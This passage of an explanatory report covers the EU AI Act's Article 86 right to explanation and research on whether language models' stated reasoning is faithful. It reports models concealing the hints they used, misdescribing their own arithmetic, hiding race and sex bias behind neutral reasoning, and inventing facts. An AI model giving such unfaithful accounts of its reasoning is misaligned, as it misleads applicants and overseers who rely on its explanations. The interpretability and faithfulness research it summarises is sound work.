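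Article 86 of the AI Act reaches further in that respect. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, whether or not a human was involved. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who had read a software ranking could ask the employer for reasons. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have limited practical effect because it is overshadowed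 by the GDPR right.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, confirms that this year's amendments did not change the Act's general starting date. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems.

Even so, applicants may find the right hard to use for now. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, and for Annex III systems they apply from 2 December 2027. A deployer could argue that until then no system counts as high-risk and nobody can invoke Article 86. The Act's exemption for systems already on the market, read literally, covers this right too. A court might reject both arguments, since legislators who wanted to postpone Article 86 could have listed it among the postponed provisions.

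### The stated reasoning of language models

Language models can write out their reasoning, so a deployer can easily get a fluent explanation of every output. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how faithfully such reasoning reflects what led to the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

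Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39 per cent. The rates were lower on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

Newer models have replaced both, and their rates may differ. A model can also easily use a hint without writing anything down. A long calculation may require written steps, which are then more likely to be faithful. But many decisions about people are more like using a hint than doing a long calculation. Karvonen and Marks found that models in their hiring tests favoured candidates by race and sex while their written reasoning showed no sign of it.

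A bank that copies a language model's stated reasons into a refusal letter risks giving the applicant a plausible but false explanation. It should treat those reasons as guesses and test them. If the stated reason is high debt, the bank can lower the debt in the application, run the model again several times and see whether the decision changes.

### Circuits inside language models

Researchers can also look inside the model for the process that actually produces its answers. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using features, which are units that each respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or words that rhyme. They then traced how features influenced other features as the model worked towards an answer. A chain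 of features that together perform a task is called a circuit.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas, which then activated features for Austin. The researchers tested this by replacing the Texas features with California features, and the model's answer changed to Sacramento. An intervention like this is much better evidence of faithfulness than a convincing explanation, because it shows that changing the supposed cause changes the result.

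The study also found that the model gave an unfaithful explanation of its own arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the standard method taught in school.

Another circuit helps to explain why models invent facts. By default, features in Claude 3.5 Haiku produced an "I don't know" response, but features for familiar names switched this default off. If a name was familiar but the model had little other information about the person, it could make something up. A developer could use this finding to design tests with such names.

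These methods gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Tracing a single short prompt could take hours, and the imitation network left part of the model's behaviour unexplained. A bank that receives thousands of applications a day could not have explained its decisions this way.

Researchers at OpenAI tried something closer to Rudin's advice in November 2025. They trained small language models in which most of the connections were zero, so that each part could influence only a few others. This let them isolate complete circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in code with the same kind of mark that opened it. These models were far smaller than the ones companies deploy, and they needed much more computing power than ordinary networks of the same ability.
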